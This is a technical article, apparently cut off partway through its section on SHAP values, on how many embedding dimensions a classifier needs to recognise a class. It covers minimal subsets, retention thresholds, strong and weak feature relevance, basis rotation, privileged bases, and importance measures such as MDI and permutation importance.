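# How many embedding dimensions a classifier needs, and what the answer says about the representation

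## Embeddings, classifiers and the meaning of "enough" dimensions

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model produces for an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a patch of land. Each position in the list is a dimension. Similar inputs get similar lists, so a program can compare two inputs by the distance between their embeddings, or classify inputs by learning which region of the space belongs to which class. The number of dimensions varies widely between models. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) describes a Google model for text, images, video and audio that uses 3,072 dimensions by default. Google's AlphaEarth embedding, which summarises a year of satellite and other observations for each ten-metre square of land, has 64.

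Google's introductory lesson *Embeddings* uses food as its example. One invented dimension runs from least to most like a sandwich, with borscht at one end and shawarma at the other. Another measures how much a dish resembles a dessert, and it places apple strudel far from the hot dog. Real dimensions seldom have such readable meanings, because training sets their values and nobody assigns them topics. The information about a class may also lie along a direction, which is any weighted mixture of dimensions, instead of along a single dimension. The axes that define the coordinates are called the basis. Rotating the basis changes every number in every embedding but keeps all distances and angles the same.

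To find out whether an embedding contains information about a class, researchers freeze the model, compute embeddings for labelled examples and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called such classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers because they measure a model without altering it. Their linear probes score each class with a learned weighted sum of the dimensions plus a constant, then convert the scores into probabilities. Other studies use decision trees or other non-linear classifiers, which can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses, so the same embedding can give different results with different probes.

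A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. Many studies compare the score with a weak baseline, such as always guessing the most common class or training the same probe on a network with random weights. Random networks can be surprisingly strong baselines, though. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Work on minimal subsets instead uses a classifier that receives all the dimensions as its baseline, and measures how close a classifier with fewer can come.

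### The minimal subset

Write D for the full set of dimensions, S for any subset of it, and P(S) for the performance of a classifier that receives only the dimensions in S. Given a retention threshold t, a minimal subset is a smallest S for which

P(S) ≥ t × P(D).

With t = 0.98, the subset must reach 98% of the baseline.

In a two-dimensional example from *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003), two equally common classes form round clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The best possible classifier is right 92.1% of the time with both coordinates and 84.1% of the time with one. One coordinate thus retains 91.3% of the baseline accuracy, which is below a 98% threshold, so the minimal subset has two members. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one new axis passes through both centres and the other has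 no bearing on the class, so a single coordinate reaches 92.1% and the minimal subset has one member. The rotation doesn't change the baseline or the points' positions relative to each other, so the size of the minimal subset depends on the basis as well as the embedding.

Several subsets can tie for smallest. If two dimensions are exact copies of each other, for example, a subset can use either one. A subset can also outperform the baseline, because adding dimensions sometimes lowers performance. Extra information never hurts an ideal classifier, but real classifiers learn from limited data. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that the accuracy of one of their probes fell on some tasks as they gave it more neurons, the usual name for the dimensions of a hidden layer.

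Choosing an embedding's length before training is a separate problem from selecting dimensions afterwards. A model trained to produce eight numbers can learn to fit the relevant information into those eight, whereas eight dimensions selected from a finished 64 hold only what training happened to put there. *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning* (2026) compared embeddings of different lengths for sorting astronomical sources into 14 classes by their changing brightness. A linear classifier did best at 128 dimensions, with 77.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class). The study nevertheless used 64, where the linear classifier came closest to a non-linear one, 1.3 percentage points behind.

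### Choices that change the count

The formula leaves several things open, and two studies can report very different numbers for the same embedding without either being wrong.

The threshold for "enough" can be relative to full performance or absolute. The formula above uses a relative threshold, as does *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), which leaves t for the user to set. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) required 99% of full performance when judging whole layers of a language model, and reported small sets of neurons that keep 97%. An absolute threshold is a fixed score. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) uses one: the model's probability for a class must stay above a set value after the experimenter masks every other feature.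 An absolute threshold is stricter for classes with lower baselines. If it is 90% accuracy, a class with a baseline of 99% can lose nine points and still pass, while a class with a baseline of 85% has no sufficient subset.

How many dimensions are enough depends on the level of the threshold as much as on its kind. In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) needed only eight of the AlphaEarth embedding's 64 dimensions to reach 98% of the baseline for cropland. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tested whether any dimension of the same embedding could be dropped without losing accuracy, and concluded that none could. In its test in Maine, dropping the three least useful dimensions lowered a random forest's accuracy from 92.96% to 92.89%, a difference of seven cases in ten thousand. The two results are compatible, but the second also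 shows that a threshold of exactly 100% is fragile, since a difference that small can easily come from the choice of test examples.

After removing dimensions, researchers can retrain the classifier or keep it fixed. Suppose two dimensions are copies, with the value 1.5 for every member of a class and 0.5 for everything else. A classifier that averages them and answers yes above 1 is always right. If one copy is set to zero and the classifier is kept fixed, members average 0.75, so it answers no to everything and its accuracy on a balanced test drops from 100% to 50%. Retraining it on the remaining copy brings accuracy back to 100%. Testing the fixed classifier therefore shows what it relies on, while retraining shows what information is still there. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, wanted to explain individual decisions of trained models, so they kept the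 model fixed and looked for the smallest set of input values that would still produce the same decision. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what a part of a layer contains, so they trained a new probe for each subset. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues also retrain.

A classifier can separate one class from everything else or tell all the classes apart. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, each with its own dimension that is 1 for members and 0 for the rest. Identifying any single class takes one dimension. Telling all ten apart takes nine, because the classifier can identify the tenth by elimination. With only eight, it has to guess between two classes, and its accuracy falls to 90%. So even if each class needs only a few dimensions, a complete map may need many more. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues test each land-cover class against the other ten combined. In *Finding Neurons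 in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train sparse probes (classifiers limited to k neurons) on language models, and they also turn every category into a set of yes-or-no tasks.

Finally, a study has to choose which subsets to test. The definition requires the best subset of each size, but most researchers rank the dimensions by importance and test the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. Nanda and colleagues instead draw subsets at random and ask how large a subset has to be for the average one to pass. Leaving sampling error aside, both methods can overstate the true minimum but not understate it, because the best subset of a given size is by definition at least as good as the top-ranked dimensions or a random draw of the same size.

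### Why researchers rank dimensions

Researchers settle for a ranking because there are so many subsets to test. There are d!/(k!(d−k)!) ways to choose k dimensions out of d. An embedding with 64 dimensions, which is short for an embedding, has 2,016 pairs, and a computer can test those one by one. But it has 4,426,165,368 subsets of eight, and testing them all at one second per classifier would take about 140 years. Just proving that eight is the minimum would mean ruling out all 621 million subsets of seven.

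Ranking the dimensions takes far less computation than testing every subset. One classifier trained on all 64 dimensions supplies the importance scores, and eight more are trained on the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top eight. Greedy search, which adds whichever dimension helps most at each step, falls between the two methods and needs 484 classifiers to reach eight dimensions.

These shortcuts are not guaranteed to find the best subset in general. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of dimensions grows. Peña and Nilsson go further in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*. They prove that if a search for the best subset of a fixed size skips any subset of that size, the skipped subset is the best one for some distribution of data, and by an arbitrarily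 large margin. They construct that distribution for the proof, so the result is little guide to how badly a ranking does on a typical embedding. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered the candidates and could then compute subsets that are provably optimal for their probes.

Guyon and Elisseeff give simpler examples of how ranking variables by their individual scores goes wrong. Two variables can be useless separately but separate the classes perfectly together, as when the answer is yes only if exactly one of them is high. The ranking puts both at the bottom. It can also fill the top places with near-copies, when one copy and a weaker but complementary variable would work better.

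Even when exhaustive search is feasible, testing many subsets on the same data tends to find features that suit that particular test set, as Princeton University's *Exhaustive Methods* points out. The best of four billion candidates probably scored well partly by chance. Guyon and Elisseeff mention cases in which a coarser search generalises better for this reason. A minimal subset found by ranking is best read as an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, because a smaller subset might also be enough.

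### What a 98% threshold permits

How strict a 98% threshold is depends on the baseline accuracy. In a balanced two-class task, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the full classifier reaches 90%, a subset of dimensions needs only 88.2% to meet the threshold. Its margin over guessing is then 38.2 points instead of 40, which is 95.5% of the original margin, and errors rise from 100 to 118 per thousand cases.

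With a baseline of 99%, the subset's accuracy may fall to 97.0%. This drop of about two percentage points roughly triples the errors, from 10 per thousand to about 30. In general, if a is the baseline accuracy and t is the fraction of it that the subset must keep, errors can grow by a factor of up to 1 + (1 − t) × a/(1 − a), which rises steeply as a approaches 1.

| Baseline accuracy | Lowest accuracy allowed | Errors per 1,000 | Growth in errors | Skill above chance kept |
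|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 400 to 412 | 1.03 times | 88.0% |
| 75% | 73.5% | 250 to 265 | 1.06 times | 94.0% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 100 to 118 | 1.18 times | 95.5% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 10 to 30 | 2.98 times | 96.0% |

The same threshold is therefore far more lenient for easy classes when the loss is measured in errors. If a study finds that an easy class needs three dimensions and a hard one needs ten, part of the gap may come from the threshold, which allows errors to triple for the easy class but barely increase for the hard one. When the loss is measured in skill above chance, the threshold is about equally lenient for 90% and 99% baselines, and the weakest classifiers may lose the largest share of their skill. A study that publishes the whole curve of performance against number of dimensions lets readers apply whichever standard suits their purpose.

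Unbalanced data can make the threshold meaningless. If one example in ten belongs to the class, a classifier that always predicts no is right 90% of the time. If the baseline accuracy is 91.5%, a threshold of 98% of the baseline is 89.7%, so a classifier that uses no dimensions passes. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the examples or by using a score that ignores true negatives, such as F1, which combines the share of yes predictions that are correct with the share of class members the classifier finds. Gurnee and colleagues use F1.

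Once the procedure is fixed, we can measure how many dimensions are enough to recognise a class, but it is harder to determine what that number implies about the contents of the embedding. If eight dimensions out of 64 are enough to recognise cropland, the other 56 might contain nothing about cropland, or they might repeat the same information several times over. The count would be eight in both cases. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model that produced the embedding uses the information the probe found. Antverg and Belinkov tested this in language models by altering selected neurons and observing the predictions. They found that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

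## What theory says a minimal subset can mean

A subset of dimensions is sufficient for a class if it meets the retention threshold. A dimension is necessary if every sufficient subset contains it. A minimal subset is sufficient by definition, but its members may not be necessary. Testing whether one of the eight cropland dimensions is necessary would require retraining the classifier on the other 63. If the classifier still meets the threshold, that dimension is not necessary.

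Every dimension in a smallest possible subset contributes, since removing any one leaves a subset that fails. A dimension from outside the subset might still replace the removed one. A subset taken from a ranking lacks even this guarantee, because a dimension that nearly copies another can rank in the top eight without adding anything.

### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, sorted features by what they offer an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class for every combination of feature values. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if the classifier can do without it when all the others are present, but would benefit from it when it has only some of them. Any other feature is irrelevant. Write Y for the class, X for the feature and R for all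 the other features. X is strongly relevant if, for some values,

p(Y | X, R) ≠ p(Y | R).

It is weakly relevant if the two sides are always equal but become unequal for some smaller set of features in place of R.

Kohavi and John's example has five yes-or-no features. The class is yes when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is yes. Feature 4 is always the opposite of feature 2, and feature 5 is always the opposite of feature 3. Feature 1 is strongly relevant, because nothing can replace it. Features 2 and 4 are weakly relevant, because either can replace the other, and features 3 and 5 are irrelevant. The minimal subsets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. A search that returns {1, 2} leaves out feature 4, which determines the class when combined with feature 1, along with the irrelevant features 3 and 5.

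The 56 dimensions outside the cropland subset could likewise be weakly relevant or irrelevant. Training a second probe on them can prove that they contain information about cropland, but can't easily rule it out. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the model.

A feature can also be relevant without being useful to a particular classifier. In another of Kohavi and John's examples, the class is yes if feature 3 is yes or if features 1 and 2 are both yes. All three features are relevant. But a classifier that can only predict yes when every feature on a list is yes does best with feature 3 alone, at 87.5% accuracy, and does worse if it has to use another feature as well.

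Even a strongly relevant feature can be useless for accuracy. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) shows this with a feature that moves the probability of a class between 0% and 50%. The feature is informative, but predicting that the class is absent is always the best guess, so using the feature can't improve accuracy. A minimal subset chosen for accuracy may therefore omit a dimension with unique information about a rare class.

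The opposite error is to select a feature that only appears to be sufficient. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. If the data are medical records that include social security numbers, it picks the number alone, because no two patients share one. The number is useless for diagnosing a new patient. A sufficiency test therefore needs examples that were not used to select the features.

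### Finding a predictive set and finding everything relevant

Nilsson and colleagues separate two problems that researchers often treat as one. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification. The all-relevant problem is to find every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant.

Nilsson and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten features in five pairs. In each pair, one feature contains a signal about the class and the other is a noisy copy of it. All ten features correlate with the class, but the ideal classifier adds up the five originals and ignores the copies. When they trained a linear classifier on samples of up to 100 examples, it made fewer errors with the five originals than with all ten. The five originals are therefore the better set for predicting the class, but a list of every feature related to the class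 should include all ten.

The distinction matters in genetics, where researchers have often picked genes for their predictive power and then studied them as possible causes of disease. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. Many of these proteins play a part in cancer. But cells often contain so little of them that the measurements are noisy, so a search for good predictors tends to miss their genes.

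The two problems also differ in difficulty. Nilsson and colleagues prove that if every combination of feature values is possible, as it is when each measurement includes some random noise, the minimal-optimal set is unique and contains only strongly relevant features. With enough data, a researcher can find it by removing each feature in turn and keeping those whose removal makes the classifier worse. For a 64-dimensional embedding, that means 64 retrained classifiers plus the baseline. The all-relevant problem is still intractable under this condition. A feature may be informative only in combination with one particular set of others, so proving one dimension irrelevant could require checking it against all 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) subsets of the rest.

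This fast method is consistent with Peña and Nilsson's proof that a search for the best subset of a fixed size must be exhaustive, because it finds the set that preserves the best possible accuracy exactly. A researcher who accepts 98% of the baseline still needs the exhaustive search. In either case, a minimal subset solves a minimal-optimal problem, whereas finding where an embedding holds information about cropland is an all-relevant problem.

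### Why there can be many minimal subsets

A minimal subset can use either of two identical dimensions, so if each of eight selected dimensions has one exact copy, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally good minimal subsets. Which one a study publishes depends on arbitrary details of the selection procedure. For the same reason, a ranking might include one copy for cropland and the other for grassland, and the two would look like separate detectors although they hold the same numbers.

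Exact copies are rare in noisy data, and Nilsson and colleagues' theorem rules out ties between minimal subsets when the subset must preserve the best possible accuracy. With a 98% threshold, ties can occur. Suppose two dimensions have independent noise, and each separates two equally common classes by five standard deviations. Either one alone gives 99.4% accuracy, and together they give 99.98%. Only the pair achieves the best possible accuracy, but each dimension passes the 98% threshold on its own, so there are two minimal subsets of size one.

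Researchers studying gene activity encountered this problem two decades ago. In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted whether the cancer would soon spread. Other teams' lists shared few genes with it. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the original data with the original method to test whether different patients and equipment were enough to explain the mismatch. The data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. Using 77 of the patients, they ranked the genes by correlation with the outcome, then trained one classifier on the top 70, another on genes 71 to 140, and so on down the list.

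Seven of the lower groups predicted as well as the top 70, including the group of genes 701 to 770. Ein-Dor and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 1,000 different divisions of the patients. In more than 70% of those divisions, at least one lower group matched or beat the top one. The top 70 also changed with the choice of patients. Any two training sets had at least 58 of their 77 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers resampled the data to imitate independent groups of patients, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

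The test groups had only 19 patients, so one more error changed the error rate by about five percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between gene sets. Embedding studies often have thousands of labelled examples, which makes their rankings steadier, but more data doesn't remove redundancy. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes that correlated with the outcome, of which about a tenth were expected to be false positives, so many different groups of 70 could be useful.

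### One direction, many coordinates

Redundancy makes it ambiguous which coordinates belong to a minimal subset, and the choice of axes makes it ambiguous how many are needed. A linear two-class probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a cut-off, so its prediction depends only on the input's position along one direction in the embedding. If we rotate the embedding so that one axis lies along that direction, the coordinate on that axis gives the same predictions as all 64 gave before. This is true of any linear two-class probe on any embedding.

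With K classes, a linear probe computes K sums and picks the largest. Only the differences between the sums affect the choice, and K − 1 differences determine all the others, so the probe needs at most K − 1 directions. A linear probe that separated all 11 land-cover classes in the AlphaEarth study would use at most 10 directions of the 64-dimensional space, and a linear test for cropland alone would use one. If the cropland test needs eight coordinates, that is partly because of how the cropland direction happens to lie relative to the axes.

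Suppose two equally common classes in a 64-dimensional embedding have centres 4 standard deviations apart, and the noise is independent and equally large in every dimension. The best cut-off lies halfway, 2 standard deviations from each centre, and gives 97.7% accuracy. If the centres differ along only one axis, that coordinate alone reaches 97.7%, and the other 63 contain only noise.

Now rotate the embedding so that the difference is the same size on all 64 axes. Each coordinate separates the centres by 4/√64 = 0.5 standard deviations. Because the noise is independent, the squares of the separations add up, and k coordinates together give a separation of

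4 × √(k/64).

| Coordinates kept | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 59.9% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| 16 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 32 | 2.83 | 92.1% |
| 48 | 3.46 | 95.8% |
| 64 | 4.00 | 97.7% |

A 98% threshold requires 95.77% accuracy. The classifier reaches 95.67% with 47 coordinates and 95.84% with 48, so the minimal subset has 48 coordinates. Before the rotation it had one, although the rotation doesn't change the information about the class.

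Before the rotation, one coordinate is strongly relevant and 63 are irrelevant. Afterwards all 64 are strongly relevant, because each adds a little information that is not in the others. Removing any one of them lowers accuracy only from 97.72% to 97.64%, so no single coordinate is necessary for keeping 98% of the full accuracy. Testing dimensions one at a time would therefore make the whole embedding look dispensable, even though at most 16 can be removed together.

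A count of eight would result if the difference were spread evenly over ten axes, but many uneven arrangements would also produce it. The count also depends on how difficult the class is. When the difference is spread over all 64 axes, the minimal subset grows from 48 to 56 if the centres are only 2 standard deviations apart. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so a rotation can change a tree's accuracy even when it receives every dimension.

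### When the axes are special

If a model's axes are arbitrary, the number of coordinates a class needs reveals little about what the model has learned. In many networks, the axes have no special mathematical role. Rotating a layer's output and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Operations that act on each coordinate separately break this symmetry. For example, a common activation function sets every negative coordinate to zero, which has a different effect after a rotation. Researchers call a basis privileged when something in the model's design or training favours its axes over other directions.

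*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the role of activation functions by designing new ones that favour a different set of directions. After training, the embeddings clustered around the new directions instead of the usual axes.

In transformers, the networks behind most language models, layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. No activation function acts on the stream directly, so its axes should be arbitrary, but in practice they aren't, which is called having a privileged basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the updates separately for each weight. When Caples and Neuhaus (2024) replaced Adam with ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't do this scaling, the privileged basis disappeared,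 as they report in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special the axes are in 12 language models. They took a target, such as a linguistic feature, a unit of another model or a small region of a reader's brain, and found the single axis that correlated best with it. Then they checked the correlation on new text. They repeated this after random rotations of the model's representation, and again after a rotation optimised to make the match as close as possible.

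The original axes did slightly but consistently better than random ones. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. For linguistic features, their average advantage ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for sensory properties of words. The optimised rotation did far better than the original axes for both features and other models, and a single rotation worked about equally well for all 16 feature tasks. One set of axes therefore suits all these features much better than the set that training produced.

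De Varda and colleagues also trained linear probes on all the coordinates and found that the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original basis than after random rotation. Minimal subsets in language models are therefore probably somewhat smaller than they would be with random axes, and larger than they could be with the best axes. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during it, so it comes mostly from learning.

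These results don't transfer directly to a satellite embedding. De Varda and colleagues note that the axes of image-recognition networks come much closer to the best possible alignment than those of language models, so the type of model seems to matter. The most direct check would be to rotate the satellite embedding at random and count again how many dimensions the classifier needs.

### How many dimensions several concepts need

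Even in a privileged basis, each feature can have its own axis only if there are at least as many axes as features. Language models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they do so by assigning features to directions that overlap slightly. A probe for one feature then also picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small if only a few features are present in any one input.

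Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room this takes. Let m be the number of features and s the largest number present at once. If each active feature disturbs a probe by less than ε/s, the total error stays below ε. Random directions overlap this little once the number of dimensions is of the order of s² log m, for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes can't manage with much less, because the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of

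(s²/log s) × log(m/s).

If an embedding stores m possible features, with at most s present at once, non-linear decoding needs only about s log(m/s) dimensions. For a fixed s, the number of features an embedding can store therefore grows exponentially with its length. With linear probes, however, doubling s roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. The formulas leave out constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate how many features fit into 64 dimensions.

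A random direction has some weight on almost every axis. In an embedding that represents features as random directions, most features would be spread across many coordinates, and most coordinates would contribute to many features. A dimension could then appear in several classes' minimal subsets without representing anything those classes have in common.

A simpler bound applies when the concepts can occur in every combination. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers c concepts, such as shape, colour and size, each with n possible values. It proves that if linear probes identify every value correctly in all nᶜ combinations, the embedding must have at least c dimensions. The number of values doesn't affect this minimum, because a linear classifier can divide a line into any number of intervals.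 If each probe may produce only two scores, one for yes and one for no, the minimum rises to 1 + c(n − 1). For six concepts with ten values each, the minimum is six dimensions in general and 55 if the probes are restricted to two scores.

Superposition isn't subject to the bound of one dimension per concept because it doesn't have to handle every combination of concepts. Garg and colleagues assume that only a few features are present at once, whereas Uselis and colleagues require the probes to work for all combinations. A land-cover map is less demanding than either because its classes exclude one another. Together they form a single concept with 11 values, so the minimum is one dimension. These theorems don't require as many as eight dimensions for cropland, so that number must come from the geometry of the particular embedding, the classifier and the threshold.

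### What untrained encoders can do

A probe can reach high accuracy from a few dimensions even if the model has not learned to recognise the class, because the information may already have been easy to extract from the input. A network with random weights transforms its input without necessarily destroying the information in it, and a probe can learn to classify from the transformed version.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, turned sentences into embeddings with random networks. They compared these on ten language tasks with two trained sentence encoders, InferSent and SkipThought (which took about a month to train). The best random encoder for each task scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought. The random encoders did start from pre-trained word embeddings, and SkipThought used older ones. The experiment isolates the contribution of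 training the sentence encoder itself, which was small.

Accuracy also depended on the number of dimensions. Pooling the 300-dimensional word embeddings gave 81.5% accuracy at sorting questions by type. When Wieting and Kiela used random weights to expand the embeddings to 4,096 dimensions before pooling, accuracy rose to 88.8%. So when a long trained embedding outperforms a short untrained one, the gain may come from its length rather than its training.

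*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a trained network that designs molecules with an untrained copy. Linear probes predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had achieved something that the probes didn't detect.

Untrained networks do much worse on some other tests. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on a tenth of the possible combinations of concepts and tested them on unseen combinations. An untrained version of the image model CLIP was consistently among the least accurate encoders. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of three language models for readable features. Its detection score, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68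 in untrained copies. Of 175 candidate features, none reached 0.75 in two of the untrained copies, and 11 did in the third.

Training may therefore affect how many dimensions a probe needs even where it barely changes the probe's accuracy on the full embedding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing findings with those from randomised alternatives, including untrained networks and random rotations. For minimal subsets, this would mean running the same selection procedure on an untrained network and on a randomly rotated copy of the trained embedding. If a class needs eight dimensions in the trained embedding and 40 after a random rotation, the small count depends on the axes. If an untrained encoder with the same number of embedding dimensions matches the accuracy using eight of them, the count is not evidence of learning.

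## How dimensions are ranked and ablated

A search for a minimal subset of dimensions usually has two steps. An attribution method first scores each dimension, and an ablation then measures how performance changes as the researcher adds or removes the highest-scoring ones. Correlated dimensions can distort both the scores and the ablation results.

A small example shows how the attribution methods differ. Suppose an embedding describes 100 patches of land, 50 of which are cropland. Dimension A is high for 45 of the cropland patches and 5 of the others. Dimension B is high only for those 5 non-cropland patches, so it can correct A's errors on them. A third dimension, A′, is high for exactly the same patches as A. The best classifier is 95% accurate with A and B, 90% with A alone and 55% with B alone. Replacing A with A′ does not change these accuracies.

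### Mean decrease in impurity

Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) is the importance score built into tree-based classifiers. A decision tree splits the examples by comparing one dimension with a cut-off, and chooses the split that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure of a group's impurity is the Gini index,

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

where p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K classes in the group. G is 0 if the group contains only one class and 0.5 if it contains two in equal numbers.

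The 100 patches start with G = 0.5. Splitting on A produces two groups of 50, one with 45 cropland patches and one with 5. Each has G = 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so A's decrease is 0.32. Splitting the first group on B then separates its classes completely, which reduces its G from 0.18 to 0. That group holds half of the patches, so B's decrease is half of 0.18, or 0.09. A dimension's MDI is the sum of its decreases within a tree, averaged over all the trees.

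A random forest trains many trees on resampled data and lets each split choose from a random selection of dimensions. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, this prevents any one of a group of correlated features from dominating. If half of the trees use A and half use A′, A and A′ each score 0.16, while B keeps its 0.09. The thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also reports that fully redundant features share importance equally, so members of larger groups score lower. With four copies of A, each would score 0.08 and rank below B.

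Correlation can also raise MDI scores. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) considers an outcome to which four features contribute equally, two of them near-copies of each other. A split on either copy captures the effect of both, so each looks twice as strong as an independent feature and tends to be chosen for the early splits.

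MDI has other biases that don't depend on correlation. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) showed that forest importance scores are unreliable when features differ in scale or number of categories. A feature with many possible cut-offs has more chances to produce a good split by luck. In a simulation with 120 examples, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) found that features with dozens of distinct values scored nearly three times as high as a yes-or-no feature. This bias matters less for embeddings, because every dimension usually takes many values.

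Noise is a more serious problem for embeddings. A split on an irrelevant dimension still reduces impurity a little in the training data, which inflates that dimension's score. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li and Wang, 2019) proves that this bias is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones, and corrects for it by calculating the score with the examples that each tree did not train on. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents another correction that takes barely longer to compute than ordinary MDI.

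### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a fixed classifier's error increases when one dimension's values are shuffled among the test examples. If a tree uses A and B but not A′, the copy of A, shuffling A lowers its expected accuracy from 95% to 52.5%, shuffling B lowers it to 88%, and shuffling A′ has no effect. The score therefore describes one trained classifier, and the scores of A and A′ would be swapped for a tree that used A′ instead of A.

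If a classifier relies on several correlated features, they can all appear unimportant. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* demonstrates this with a random forest trained on measurements of breast tumours. The forest is about 97% accurate, yet shuffling any single feature barely changes its accuracy.

Permutation can also exaggerate the importance of correlated features. Shuffling A creates patches where A is high and A′ is low, a combination that never occurs in the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to testing a medical model on pregnant men. The classifier has to extrapolate to these patches, and its errors on them inflate the importance score.

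Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of them were correlated with each other at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three with that weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all the features correctly because it had learned the right formula and could extrapolate safely. Hooker and Mentch published a later version of the paper with Zhou in 2021.

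Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated this simulation and calculated how much each feature contributes beyond what the others supply. For each feature in the pair, correlation reduces this contribution from 0.167 to 0.033. Ordinary permutation scores instead stayed near the uncorrelated value for linear regression and the neural network, and rose for the random forest.

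Borgonovo and colleagues then predicted each feature from the others and shuffled only the part that the prediction missed. This brought the scores for linear regression and the neural network close to the correct values, while those for the random forest varied more. On the Boston house-price data, the correction reduced one feature's score in a regression model from about 220 to 0.72. It changed a random forest's scores much less, so the size of the problem depends on the classifier.

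Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed an earlier remedy in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, which was to shuffle a feature only among examples with similar values of the correlated features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many features, these groups have to be broad, which brings extrapolation back. Even when the method works as intended, it estimates the same quantity as removing the feature and retraining, so features that nearly duplicate each other receive low scores.

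### SHAP values

SHAP values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To apply the rule to accuracy, a researcher adds the dimensions one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If S is the set of dimensions added before dimension i, its contribution in that order is

P(S with i) − P(S).

With no dimensions, accuracy is 50%. A adds 40 percentage points whenever it comes before A′ and nothing when it comes after, so its average contribution is 20 points. A′ also gets 20, and B gets 5. The three values add up to the full gain of 45 points.

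SHAP applies this rule to the classifier's output for a single input. To rank dimensions, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values over many inputs, as Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*. Calculating the values exactly by retraining would require a separate classifier for each of the 2⁶⁴ subsets of a 64-dimensional embedding. SHAP instead keeps one classifier and averages its output over substitute values for the missing dimensions.

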